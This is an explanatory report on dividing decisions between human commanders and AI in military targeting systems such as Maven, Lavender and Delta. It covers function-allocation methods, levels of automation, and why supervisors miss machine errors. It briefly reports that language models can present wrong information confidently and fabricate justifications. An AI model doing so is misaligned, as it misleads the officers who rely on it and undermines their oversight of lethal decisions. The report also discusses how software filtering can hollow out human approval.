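# Dividing decisions between human commanders and AI: the risks of too much and too little automation

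## What is a command system, and which of its decisions can a machine take?

A command system consists of the people, procedures and machines through which a military commander learns what is happening, decides what to do and directs forces. It can be as small as a tent with a paper map, two radio operators and a rule about who may order artillery fire, or large enough to carry drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to thousands of screens on several continents. Machines have done part of this work for decades, especially in air defence, where aircraft and missiles move too fast for people to plot by hand. In the past ten years armed forces have added two main kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Computer vision picks out objects such as vehicles in images. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions and draft text.

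Each addition raises the problem of deciding which tasks people do, which machines do, and which both do. Engineers call this function allocation. In a command system, some of those tasks end in an attack, and following one is the easiest way to see what is at stake.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose an army suspects that its enemy is storing rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. This example is invented, but its steps are close to those that *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes in exercises of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a force that deploys at short notice.

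*Sensing* comes first. Drones film the warehouse, satellites photograph it and listening posts pick up radio traffic nearby. An officer chooses what to watch and for how long, since a drone over the warehouse can't watch somewhere else. Software can fly the drones along their routes and put all the feeds on one map.

The next step is *identifying* what the pictures show. Computer-vision software can draw a box round a vehicle and label it a truck. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes this process in the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, where a yellow box appears on the screen and an analyst reviews the label.

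*Assessing* means interpreting what has been observed. For example, twelve trucks that visit an address at night may be carrying rockets, or they may be carrying vegetables for the morning market. Software can search six months of images for the same trucks, gather every report that mentions the address and estimate how far a blast would reach. An analyst still has to judge whether the reports are current and whether the pattern has an innocent explanation, and a legal adviser has to judge whether the law permits an attack, given who lives next door.

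*Choosing* means comparing courses of action. In public demonstrations of Maven, the user compares the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. This list is useful, but it includes only ways of striking. A person has to add alternatives such as watching for another week or leaving the warehouse alone.

*Approving* is the job of an officer with the authority to order the strike. Software can send the request up the chain of command and record the answer. It could also approve targets itself, if someone wrote a rule that any target above a certain score counts as approved.

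The next step is *acting*. A pilot releases a bomb, or a missile steers itself to the coordinates, and someone may still be able to call off the strike. The last step is *checking the result*. Software can compare images from before and after, while analysts work out what the strike destroyed, whom it killed and whether there were any rockets. If they skip this step, nobody learns about mistakes made in the earlier ones.

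A machine can do something at every one of these steps, but it is more reliable at some than at others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can use physics to compute an aircraft's flight time faster than any officer. Whether the truck drivers are soldiers is a question about human behaviour, and CSET finds that accurate models and direct data for such questions are missing. Identification lies in between, because computer vision does well on scenes like its training images and worse on others. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco's team about an algorithm whose performance fell as the weather changed. The soldiers noticed the drop and had developers at hand to improve the algorithm.

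An error in one decision can also carry over into later ones. If the software labels a bus as a rocket launcher and nobody corrects it, the fuel calculation, the approval and the bomb's guidance can all work as intended and still direct the strike at the wrong target.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adopts a similar definition, in which a human expert can accept or reject what the software suggests. An autonomous weapon commonly means one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Both can contain the same recognition software, but an analyst must approve the label it gives a target in a decision-support system, while in an autonomous weapon that label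 triggers the attack.

Probasco classes Maven as a decision-support system. A 2026 article on Israel in the legal journal *JUSTICE* similarly separates tools that suggest targets for air strikes from Iron Dome, a missile-defence system whose AI tracks incoming missiles and schedules the launch of interceptors.

A person is *in the loop* if the machine cannot act until that person approves, and *on the loop* if the machine acts unless the person stops it. For example, a sailor is on the loop when a ship's gun on its automatic setting fires at an approaching missile while the sailor holds a cut-off switch.

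The phrases describe a single task better than a whole system. In one headquarters, a person may be in the loop for strikes and on the loop for warnings of incoming drones, while software sorts ten thousand hours of video without supervision and leaves most of it unopened. The phrases also don't show how much deciding the person does. An officer who studies a file for an hour and an officer who clicks "approve" after ten seconds are both in the loop. Designers therefore also speak of levels of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does without human action or approval.

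A command system can automate too much or too little. Over-automation means giving a machine a task that it cannot do reliably, or that people cannot reliably supervise, under the conditions in which it is used. For example, a headquarters uses software trained on desert images to find rocket launchers in a snowbound city, and the two analysts on shift have no time to notice that it is marking snowploughs as launchers. Under-automation means leaving a task to people who cannot do it fast or accurately enough when a machine could, or ignoring sound machine output. For example, a base requires a sergeant to confirm every incoming drone by eye before any gun fires, and the third drone hits the base while the sergeant is still looking for the first.

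A headquarters can automate too much and too little on the same night, because it decides separately how to divide each task between people and machines. Correcting one mistake can also cause the other. For example, a commander who responds to a false alarm by ordering people to recheck every warning may react too slowly to the next real attack.

### What AI does in command systems in late 2026

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, which builds software for combining data, became the main contractor. The project produced a platform called the Maven Smart System. CSIS reports that the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can select a target that the software has detected, compare weapons, order a strike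 and watch its effects without leaving the platform. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to require eight or nine systems, and that people had to move detections between them by hand. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

Language models came to Maven through a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024 with Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the project, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can find patterns across time in thousands of computer-vision detections, and can help analysts interpret the enemy's intent and develop courses of action. The last two uses are the worrying ones. CSET gives "What will the enemy do?" as its example of a question nobody can answer with certainty, and warns that language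 models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

Maven no longer uses Claude. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, named models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the replacements and said that users who build applications choose among them (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Two staffs on the same platform may therefore get different answers to the same question. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down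 an Old System*, object that the Pentagon went from one approved vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

Maven has spread quickly. CSIS cites a figure of more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands on its list (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). NATO acquired a version in 2025 (Chatham House, 2026, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*). Many of these users may never work on a strike, because the platform now has many other uses.

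Mazol tied the growth to the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley writes that it helped them strike 13,000 in 38 days. Sources disagree about how much of the target selection AI did. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. Sankar denied that AI was picking the targets, in a television interview that also covered the US strike on a school in Minab. These statements could both be true, because software that produces a ranked list has done a good part of the selecting even if an officer approves each entry.

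The same dispute surrounds Israel's tools. According to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, Fire Factory helps plan air strikes, Gospel helps compile targets such as buildings, and Lavender helps compile human targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the Israeli military calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack. A military spokesman said that every target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander, according to Space War, but officers who had used Lavender expressed doubts to *The Guardian* about what their own role amounted to.

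Israel's newer systems cover more of the sequence. ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* describes one called Tashan, which the air force uses to locate missile launchers immediately after they fire, and another called Rom, which detects hostile drones and alerts troops. It also reports that systems the military has not disclosed include the first "AI agents", programs that carry out complex tasks independently alongside human operators. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon made a similar move in June 2026, when it launched an Agent Network for battle management, decision support and targeting.

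Ukraine's Delta reaches further down the ranks. Janes reports that Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said in August 2025 that commanders at all levels use it on laptops, tablets and phones. *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) describes one module that streams live drone video to command centres and another that lets headquarters assign zones and manage flight paths. According to UNITED24 Media, Shmyhal also said that Delta's AI identifies 70% of unique items of enemy equipment in 2.2 seconds on average. That leaves 30% for people to find, and the figure does not show how often the software marks equipment that is not there.

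### Why armed forces want it

The first pressure is the volume of data. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones filmed more than trained analysts could watch, and some footage was never reviewed. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled spending 97% of the time getting data together and 3% analysing it. In Ukraine, troops and their systems add more than 8 million objects to Delta's map every month, according to *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system*, a report by Censor.NET.

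Both defenders and attackers need to make decisions quickly. Defenders have little time to respond to an incoming drone or missile, and a mobile launcher can fire and drive off before the staff of a slow headquarters have agreed on what they saw. Probasco reports that US Army leaders hope Maven will let firing units choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour.

Staff are also in short supply. In an often-repeated comparison, Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with Maven and roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war that began in 2003. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

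The claim should be read with caution. The corps did this in exercises, which build up from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team watched one development exercise and interviewed unnamed people involved with the system, to study how the corps built Maven rather than how well it worked. The paper gives no times, hit rates or error rates for the comparison, so "performance" could mean several things. The two headcounts may not be comparable either, because about 20 people sat in the new cell, while the 2,000 seem to include everyone who supported the old one. At least 21 companies helped to develop the software that the 20 were using.

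The staffing comparison is still decent evidence that software can remove much of the clerical labour of targeting, which fits Cukor's 97%, but it is weak evidence that 20 people can judge targets as well as 2,000 did. Kahn and colleagues also overstate the claim. They cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the *time* needed to target accurately, but the original comparison is of staff.

Sankar claimed an even larger reduction in work in the October interview that Stan reports. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. With eight-hour days and a five-day week, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. It also gives the planner about 14 seconds for each strike, so someone else has to do any real checking of the targets.

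## How do designers decide which tasks go to people and which to machines?

A system in which one person plans 1,000 strikes in four hours leaves that person very few tasks, and a designer has to decide which ones. Psychologists and engineers have proposed methods for such decisions since 1951. None has fully replaced the others, and the choice of method affects how much the person using the system actually decides.

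### Fitts's list and two simpler rules

The oldest method comes from civil air traffic control. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board funded ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, to plan research on the role of people in a future control system. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) began with four possibilities. Machines could do everything, either alone or with people watching and ready to take over. People could perform a few critical functions in a mostly automatic system, or keep control themselves with the help of better displays and computers.

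To choose among these, the group compared what people and machines did well. People were better at detecting faint light and sound, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, exercising judgement, and reasoning inductively (drawing a general principle from many cases). The machines of 1951 were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, doing many things at once, and reasoning deductively, including calculation. These eleven entries became known as Fitts's list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

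Some entries rested on measurements. In one experiment, pilots sat blindfolded until they had lost their bearings. Once they could see their instruments, they took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft, much longer than an autopilot needs. The group admitted that other claims were little better than informed opinion.

A designer who applies the list breaks a job into functions and gives each one to a person or a machine, whichever performs it better. For the suspected rocket warehouse, software would compute flight times and a person would judge who the truck drivers are, which is close to CSET's distinction. Fitts and colleagues also doubted that people could supervise automatic equipment well, because inactive people grow bored and inattentive. They proposed instead that equipment check people and prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of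 space. A targeting system could similarly block any strike order for an address on a list of hospitals.

The better performer at a function may still be bad at it. An analyst may recognise snow-covered launchers more often than software does and still miss half of them. De Winter and Dodou (2011) include this complaint in their survey of the criticism, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, as well as the opposite case, in which both perform a task equally well. They also cover the objection that designers never know enough about the situation to describe every task in the list's terms. For example, recognising a truck at noon in a desert is a different task from recognising one at night in a snowstorm. The comparison also goes out of date quickly. Fitts and colleagues knew this, so they wrote only about "present-day machines" and warned that they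 could not foresee what engineers would build.

Some designers skip the comparison and automate everything they can. People then get whatever remains, which is usually the cases that programmers couldn't specify, plus the job of watching for failures. Fitts and colleagues had already explained that such a person copes badly in an emergency because a controller who takes over has to understand the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it, and somebody who has only been watching may not. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has a stricter design standard, which allows designers to automate a function only if doing so improves the system's performance without reducing people's involvement or awareness.

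Another rule gives each task to whichever performer costs less. This rule could easily be applied to Sankar's figures for strike planning. Cost is a legitimate consideration, and Fitts and colleagues thought that for any fixed budget one combination of people and machines would probably be the most efficient. But some costs come later and fall on someone else. In most of the control centres they studied, new flight progress boards kept assistants from seeing what the controllers were doing. The assistants therefore learned little on the job, and the authorities faced the expense of opening special schools. A headquarters that replaces its junior analysts with software could run short of senior ones in the same way.

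### Ten levels and four stages

Fitts's list and the two simpler rules give each function wholly to a person or wholly to a machine. In 1978 two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, described the ground in between. They were studying undersea vehicles that a distant operator controls over a poor link, so that the vehicle has to do some things by itself. The version of their scale in general use comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and runs roughly as follows:

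1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether the person hears about it.
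10. It acts without any reference to the person.

A person is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the person may learn of an action too late to stop it.

The scale gave designers terms for partial automation, but each level, like the phrases about the loop, describes a single task. A targeting system at level 8 for sorting video and level 5 for strikes has no meaningful overall level. The scale also treats control as a fixed quantity, but machines often gain control without people losing the same amount. For example, an officer who draws a no-strike zone on a map gains control when software enforces it on every order.

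Parasuraman and colleagues replaced the single number with a separate level for each of four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The ten-point scale suits the last two stages, so they described levels for the first two more loosely. For example, software that gathers information may highlight some items and leave the rest visible, or it may show the person only the items that pass a filter.

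Their procedure starts with a provisional level of automation for each stage. The designer then examines four effects on the people involved: workload, awareness of the situation, complacency (the habit of not checking a machine that is usually right) and loss of skills. High levels of automation can reduce workload and still leave people supervising the machine poorly. After adjusting the levels, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action could do, and adjusts them again.

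### A targeting cell, worked through the model

In a hypothetical cell, eight analysts and one officer watch the town with the suspected warehouse. The designer starts by automating much of the gathering and analysis of information but little of the choice of what to do.

| Stage | What software does | What people do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Flies drones along set routes, merges the feeds, marks vehicles | Choose the areas to watch | High |
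| Analysing | Links vehicles to sites and old reports, scores and ranks the sites | Check labels, open the original images | High |
| Choosing | Lists a few ways to strike a site, with flight times | Compare these with waiting or doing nothing; the officer decides | Low (3) |
| Acting | Sends the order to the firing unit after approval | Approve the order, and cancel it if necessary | Middle (5) |

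Workload is a reason to automate the early stages heavily, because eight analysts cannot watch 20 drone feeds. Awareness is harder to maintain, because an officer who sees only a finished list may not realise that cloud hid half the town all night. The designer therefore adds a map of what the sensors missed. The designer measures complacency by slipping images with wrong labels into the queue and counting how many the analysts catch. To preserve skill, each analyst spends one shift a week searching footage without the software.

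The designer next considers reliability. If the detector finds 95% of trucks in summer and 60% in snow, the designer lowers the level of automation for gathering information in winter and has analysts search by eye as well. Errors do the most harm at the choice stage, because nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. That is a reason to keep the choice at level 3 even if the software's first suggestion is usually good.

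The model doesn't specify how to weigh these effects against each other, such as how much lost skill to accept for a given reduction in work, so two competent designers could run the same tests and choose different levels of automation.

The software may make much of the choice that the table assigns to the officer. Suppose that in one night it marks 3,000 vehicles and drops 2,400 of them because its confidence in their labels is below a threshold. It groups the other 600 into 40 sites, scores the sites and shows the officer the top ten. The officer rejects seven and approves strikes on three, but the software has already removed 30 sites, as well as 2,400 vehicles that no analyst looked at.

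The scoring rule can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a site's score is the software's confidence that the site is military, multiplied by a military value from 0 to 10. The warehouse has a confidence of 0.75 and a value of 8, so it scores 6.0. A fuel depot with a confidence of 0.95 and a value of 6 scores 5.7. If the developer squares the confidence to penalise doubtful sites more heavily, the warehouse drops to 4.5 and the depot to 5.4, so the depot now ranks higher. If only one of them fits on the screen, the developer's choice of formula, made months earlier, determines which one the officer can consider.

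Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that, in AI systems for research, whoever controls which options appear can shape a decision without having any right to approve it. They warn that approval becomes ceremonial unless the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for more checks and overrule the recommendation. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, write that early decision-support systems in military surveillance have already narrowed the options before any human review. They name no system and give no measurements, so this is weak evidence about how large the effect is. The effect almost certainly exists, since any list of ten sites out of 40 leaves out 30. The open question is how often the missing 30 include a site that the officer would have chosen, or one that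 would have changed the officer's view of the ten listed.

A partial remedy is to highlight sites instead of filtering them. The designer can show all 40 sites and highlight ten, although at a minute per site this takes the officer 40 minutes instead of ten. The designer also has to recognise that ranking is part of choosing. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) provides a usable test. It sorts 361 requirements for teams of people and robots, gathered from 14 standards, reports and papers, and separates data that keep a person informed from information that steers the person's decision. The ranked list steers the officer's decision, so by this test it belongs with the choice, although the designer's table puts it under analysis.

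### The case against dividing tasks

Some critics think allocation misleads designers even when they draw the stages correctly, because it begins by comparing people with machines. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued this in 1963. He accepted all the facts in the existing versions of Fitts's list, but reasoned that once an engineer can describe a human task precisely enough to make the comparison, the engineer can generally build a machine that does the task better. The comparison therefore tends to lead designers to remove people from the system. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary. People are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the reverse, so a designer should work out how each can make up for the other.

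Fitts had noticed the same paradox a year earlier. He wrote that anyone who fully understood how a person performs a function would have a mathematical model of it, and could use that model to build a device or program a computer to do the same. In his view, if nobody can build the machine, that only shows how much psychologists still have to learn.

In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study human error in complex systems, attacked what critics call the substitution myth, the idea that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The idea fails in the targeting cell. Before the software arrived, analysts spent hours searching footage, which taught them what normal traffic at the warehouse looked like. Now that they check labels instead, they no longer pick up that knowledge, so they are less able to notice that tonight's trucks belong to the vegetable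 sellers. They also have new work that nobody planned, such as finding out why the detector marks snowploughs or explaining to the officer why a site has moved up the list. Dekker and Woods advised developers to ask how people and machines can coordinate, rather than who does what.

Parasuraman and colleagues accept much of this. Their paper's summary states that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, and they test for such changes in workload, awareness, complacency and skill. The main disagreement is over how well designers can predict these changes. The model helps a designer who can foresee how a given level of automation will affect people at a given stage, but it helps much less if the important changes come as surprises.

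Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that anyone can foresee how the level of automation will affect human performance in complex work. They re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, only four of which had participants who were not students. To those four they added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. Routine performance on the main task rose with the level of automation in one of the five, fell in another and showed no relation in the other three. Five studies of such different tasks can't prove that the level has no effect, but they give the designer of a targeting cell little reason to rely on predictions based on students who trained for a few hours. The underlying problem is a shortage of data, which Harold Price described in 1985. He wrote that allocation methods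 depend on large quantities of human performance data that someone can adjust to each new design, and that such data would probably never exist.

Several airlines that had written rigid levels of automation into their policies for pilots later dropped them, according to a 2013 report for the FAA cited by Jamieson and Skraaning. They did so because pilots switch on the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features in combinations that don't fit a single scale from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found levels useful, and nobody did.

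The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, urged the department in 2012 to abandon its debate over levels of autonomy. Its members thought levels drew attention to the machine when the department needed to design how people and machines work together. They wanted designers to set out how functions divide at each echelon of command, how the division changes during a mission, and the trade-offs of each arrangement. For the targeting cell, that would mean a separate allocation for the minutes after a rocket launch, when the officer can't spend 40 minutes on a list. Some later designs go further and let the level change during operation. Researchers still propose levels despite the board's advice. In April 2026, Annett and Giordano proposed a scale for military AI with five levels, from "assistive" to "high autonomy", and a required form of human engagement at each.

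### Mapping who depends on whom

Matthew Johnson and colleagues turned the critics' advice into a procedure called coactive design, which they set out most fully in 2014. The designer makes a table showing who depends on whom, starting with the subtasks of a job and the abilities each one needs. For each possible performer, the designer records whether it can do the subtask reliably alone, unreliably alone, only with help, or not at all. For each possible helper, the designer records whether its help is necessary, would improve reliability or speed, or is impossible.

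Each dependence then requires the partners to be able to observe what matters about each other's state, predict each other's actions well enough to plan their own, and direct each other when necessary.

One row in the targeting cell's table might be recognising launchers in snow. The software can do this alone but unreliably, and an analyst's help would make it more reliable. The analyst therefore needs to see the original image and a warning that the detector has had little training on snow and tends to mistake snowploughs for launchers. The analyst also needs a button that orders a second search with a lower threshold. A designer could not work out these requirements from the entry "Analysing: High".

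Mavridou and colleagues chose not to base their categories on levels of autonomy for a similar reason. Levels describe general ways of working together, but engineers have to write specific requirements. Their scheme includes, for example, a decision aid that suggests actions, explains its reasoning and tells the operator when it lacks the data to make a recommendation. The categories fitted 412 of 448 requirements in a second, independent collection. This is good evidence that the scheme covers human-robot teams, though a headquarters staff may need kinds of requirements that have not been written for robots.

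Coactive design is laborious. Fifty subtasks and four participants require 200 judgements, and a new version of the detector can invalidate many of them. The table also doesn't show who makes the final decision. An officer and a program may depend on each other completely even though only the officer has the authority to order a strike.

### Why Fitts's list survives

A 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which de Winter and Dodou cite, found that Fitts's list and its variants were still the most widely used method of function allocation. To explain this, de Winter and Dodou treat the list as a scientific theory and argue that it meets six criteria: its assumptions are plausible, its explanation is reasonable, people can understand it, it is as simple as it could be, it fits existing systems and it extends to new ones.

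Their best evidence is that the list roughly matches existing systems. In aviation, robotics and driving, machines mostly gather data and do routine control, while people diagnose, plan and decide. They also complain that designers can't get an explicit answer from theories of complementarity about whether to automate a particular function, which makes those theories hard to use and to refute. They point out that the 1951 report warned of lost skills and failed takeovers decades before these became standard criticisms of automation.

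This defence supports the list's reputation more than its use as a method. De Winter and Dodou present the list as a theory that explains allocations already made and say that, read this way, it is not meant to guide engineering decisions. A theory can describe designers' habits accurately even when the habits are bad. The list may also fit those allocations partly because generations of designers have learned it. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that the effort had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

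Still, the complaint about the critics is fair. Designers eventually have to assign each task to a person or a program, and advice to think about coordination isn't enough to make those assignments. Coactive design partly answers the complaint because it produces requirements that someone can build from.

### One model at every stage

De Winter and Dodou conceded in 2011 that computers had already overtaken people in some of the abilities listed as human strengths, such as recognising faces under certain conditions, and that machine learning had enabled computers to reason inductively. Language models have since extended this ability. Fitts and colleagues illustrated induction with scientists who form new principles from masses of data. Zheng and colleagues describe AI systems that generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data, some of them across large parts of a research project.

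A revised list could account for such changes by moving entries from one column to the other. Language models pose a harder problem for the stage model, because they don't stay within one stage. Suppose the officer asks one which sites near the town are worrying and what to do about them. The program searches the reports, interprets the night-time trucks as a rocket delivery, proposes three responses and drafts an order. This single request covers all four stages, and the officer, rather than a designer, has set the level of automation for each through the wording of the question, probably without noticing.

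Narrower requests don't fully restore the boundaries. If the officer asks only for a summary of the reports on the warehouse, the program is nominally at the analysis stage, but a summary that leaves out the one report about a vegetable market can make a strike look like the obvious choice.

Separate stages also gave people a place to catch mistakes before they spread. When the same language model interprets the trucks and drafts the options, any misreading passes straight into the options, which may then seem to confirm it. Language models also make coactive design harder to apply, because the analyst must be able to observe how the machine reached its answer, and CSET warned that the reasons a language model gives may be fabricated.

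Zheng and colleagues propose that designers record three things separately: the activity, the actor that performs it, and the authority to make the decisions that follow. In AutoResearchClaw, one of the systems they analyse, AI agents may advance through stages of a research project by themselves, but a human researcher controls whether the work proceeds at set checkpoints. A designer who applied this method to the targeting cell would record the removal of 30 sites from the list as the activity and the software as the actor, but would find that nobody holds the authority, because nobody thought of the removal as a decision. The designer could assign it to a senior analyst who reviews the discarded sites every morning and can restore any of them.

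This seems a real improvement on a table of stages because it still works when one program does everything. So far it only describes systems, though Zheng and colleagues offer it as a basis for comparing them by experiment. It also comes from science, where researchers can often repeat a bad experiment.

Levels of automation may survive in a stricter form, as lists of permitted actions. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, define each level of a driving system by the actions the automation can take. They simulate a driver with a computer model of human cognition and condense the driver's behaviour into a small number of states. They treat the automation and the driver as players in a game, and an algorithm searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the simulated driver does. If it finds none, the designer changes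 the permitted actions or refines the model of the driver. Simulation thus provides some of the human data that Price expected never to exist. The safety guarantee depends on how closely the simulated driver matches real drivers, and the team has tried the method on only one simplified driving scenario.

A designer could write the same kind of list for a language model in a headquarters, allowing it to search, summarise and draft orders but not send them. If the surrounding software enforces the list, it limits what the program can do to other systems, but not what an officer comes to believe after reading a summary. To check the effect on officers' beliefs in the same way, the designer would need a model of how officers respond to text, which is much harder to build than a model of how drivers steer and brake.

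## Why do people miss the errors of machines they supervise?

Having a person approve what a machine proposes works only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. People often don't notice, and researchers since the 1980s have offered two main explanations. One is automation surprise, in which the machine does something its operators did not expect and cannot immediately explain. The other is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who monitor a task instead of doing it lose awareness and skill.

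Surprise and the out-of-the-loop problem are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. An alert expert can be surprised ten minutes into a shift because of a mistaken idea of what the machine will do. The out-of-the-loop problem develops over half an hour or years of watching, and can develop even when every display is clear.

### What surprised airline pilots

Much of the evidence on automation surprise comes from airliners. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) studied Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines over three years. The 757 was an early airliner with computer screens in place of many dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. About 55% of those with more than a year on the 757 agreed that its automation still surprised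 them. About 20% said they did not understand all the modes and features of the flight management system, the computer that stores the planned route, speeds and altitudes and can fly the aircraft to follow them.

A decade later Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, surveyed 757 and 767 pilots at a different airline. Pilots with more experience of the automation felt more comfortable with it, but the answers overall closely resembled those in Wiener's survey. This counts against the idea that the first crews were only describing early problems with a new system. Both surveys measured opinions, though, and a pilot can become comfortable with a machine without understanding it any better.

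To find out what the surprises consisted of, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline and asked for detailed accounts of incidents. Only 135 replied, and pilots with an incident to report were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is a poor guide to how often surprises happen but a much better one to what they look like. In 25 reports, pilots could not picture the vertical path that the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate or understand how the computer would control the aircraft. Another 28 reports described the system changing modes without a command from the crew.

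### A descent that did not begin

One crew planned to cruise at 31,000 feet and entered that altitude in the flight computer. Air traffic control then told them to level off at 29,000 feet. They complied, but left the cruise altitude in the computer at 31,000 feet.

The display later showed that the aircraft had reached the top of descent, the point where it should start down. It stayed level even though the autopilot and the autothrottle, which sets engine power, were both on. The crew had also selected vertical navigation, the mode in which the computer follows the planned path up and down.

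By the time the crew worked out that the old cruise altitude was the cause, the aircraft had slowed from 280 knots to 190. They started the descent, but the aircraft was now above its planned path, so the computer commanded 6,000 feet a minute to get back to it. At that rate an airliner goes from 29,000 feet to sea level in less than five minutes. The descent triggered an alert at air traffic control, and the aircraft accelerated to its maximum permitted speed.

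No part of the aircraft had failed. When the crew levelled off, the computer's settings stopped matching their understanding of the flight, but the mismatch had no obvious effect until the top of descent. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes this as typical. Crews generally discover such a mismatch from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from a display, and by then they may have too little time to recover. In this case, the correction created another hazard because the aircraft descended at a rate the crew had not chosen.

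### Strong machines that report little

Pilots and instructors described cockpit automation to Woods and Sarter as strong, sometimes silent and hard to direct when time is short. It is strong because it can carry out a long sequence of actions after a single instruction, and silent when it gives little indication of what it is doing. Operators are left asking what it is doing now, why it did that and what it will do next. The crew that failed to descend needed to know that the aircraft was holding its altitude, that an old entry in the computer was the reason, and that the aircraft would dive once released.

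Woods and Sarter find that a machine is most likely to surprise its users when three conditions coincide: it acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, they have gaps in their understanding of how it works in different situations, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. At the top of descent, the aircraft should have started down by itself, the crew didn't realise that the old entry would prevent this, and no message alerted them.

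Many surprises involve modes. A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input, and a mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. Sarter and Woods tested 20 experienced pilots on an example in a simulated flight. Just before take-off, they asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at about 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the engines towards take-off power, so if the pilot only pulls the levers back, they move forward again. The pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle first. Above 64 knots, a speed the aircraft passes within seconds, the levers stay where the pilot puts them.

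These pilots handled standard tasks well, but gaps in their knowledge appeared in unusual situations, where the gaps could matter most if time was short. Ordinary flights rarely require the missing knowledge, which helps explain why a system can still surprise an operator who has worked with it for a year.

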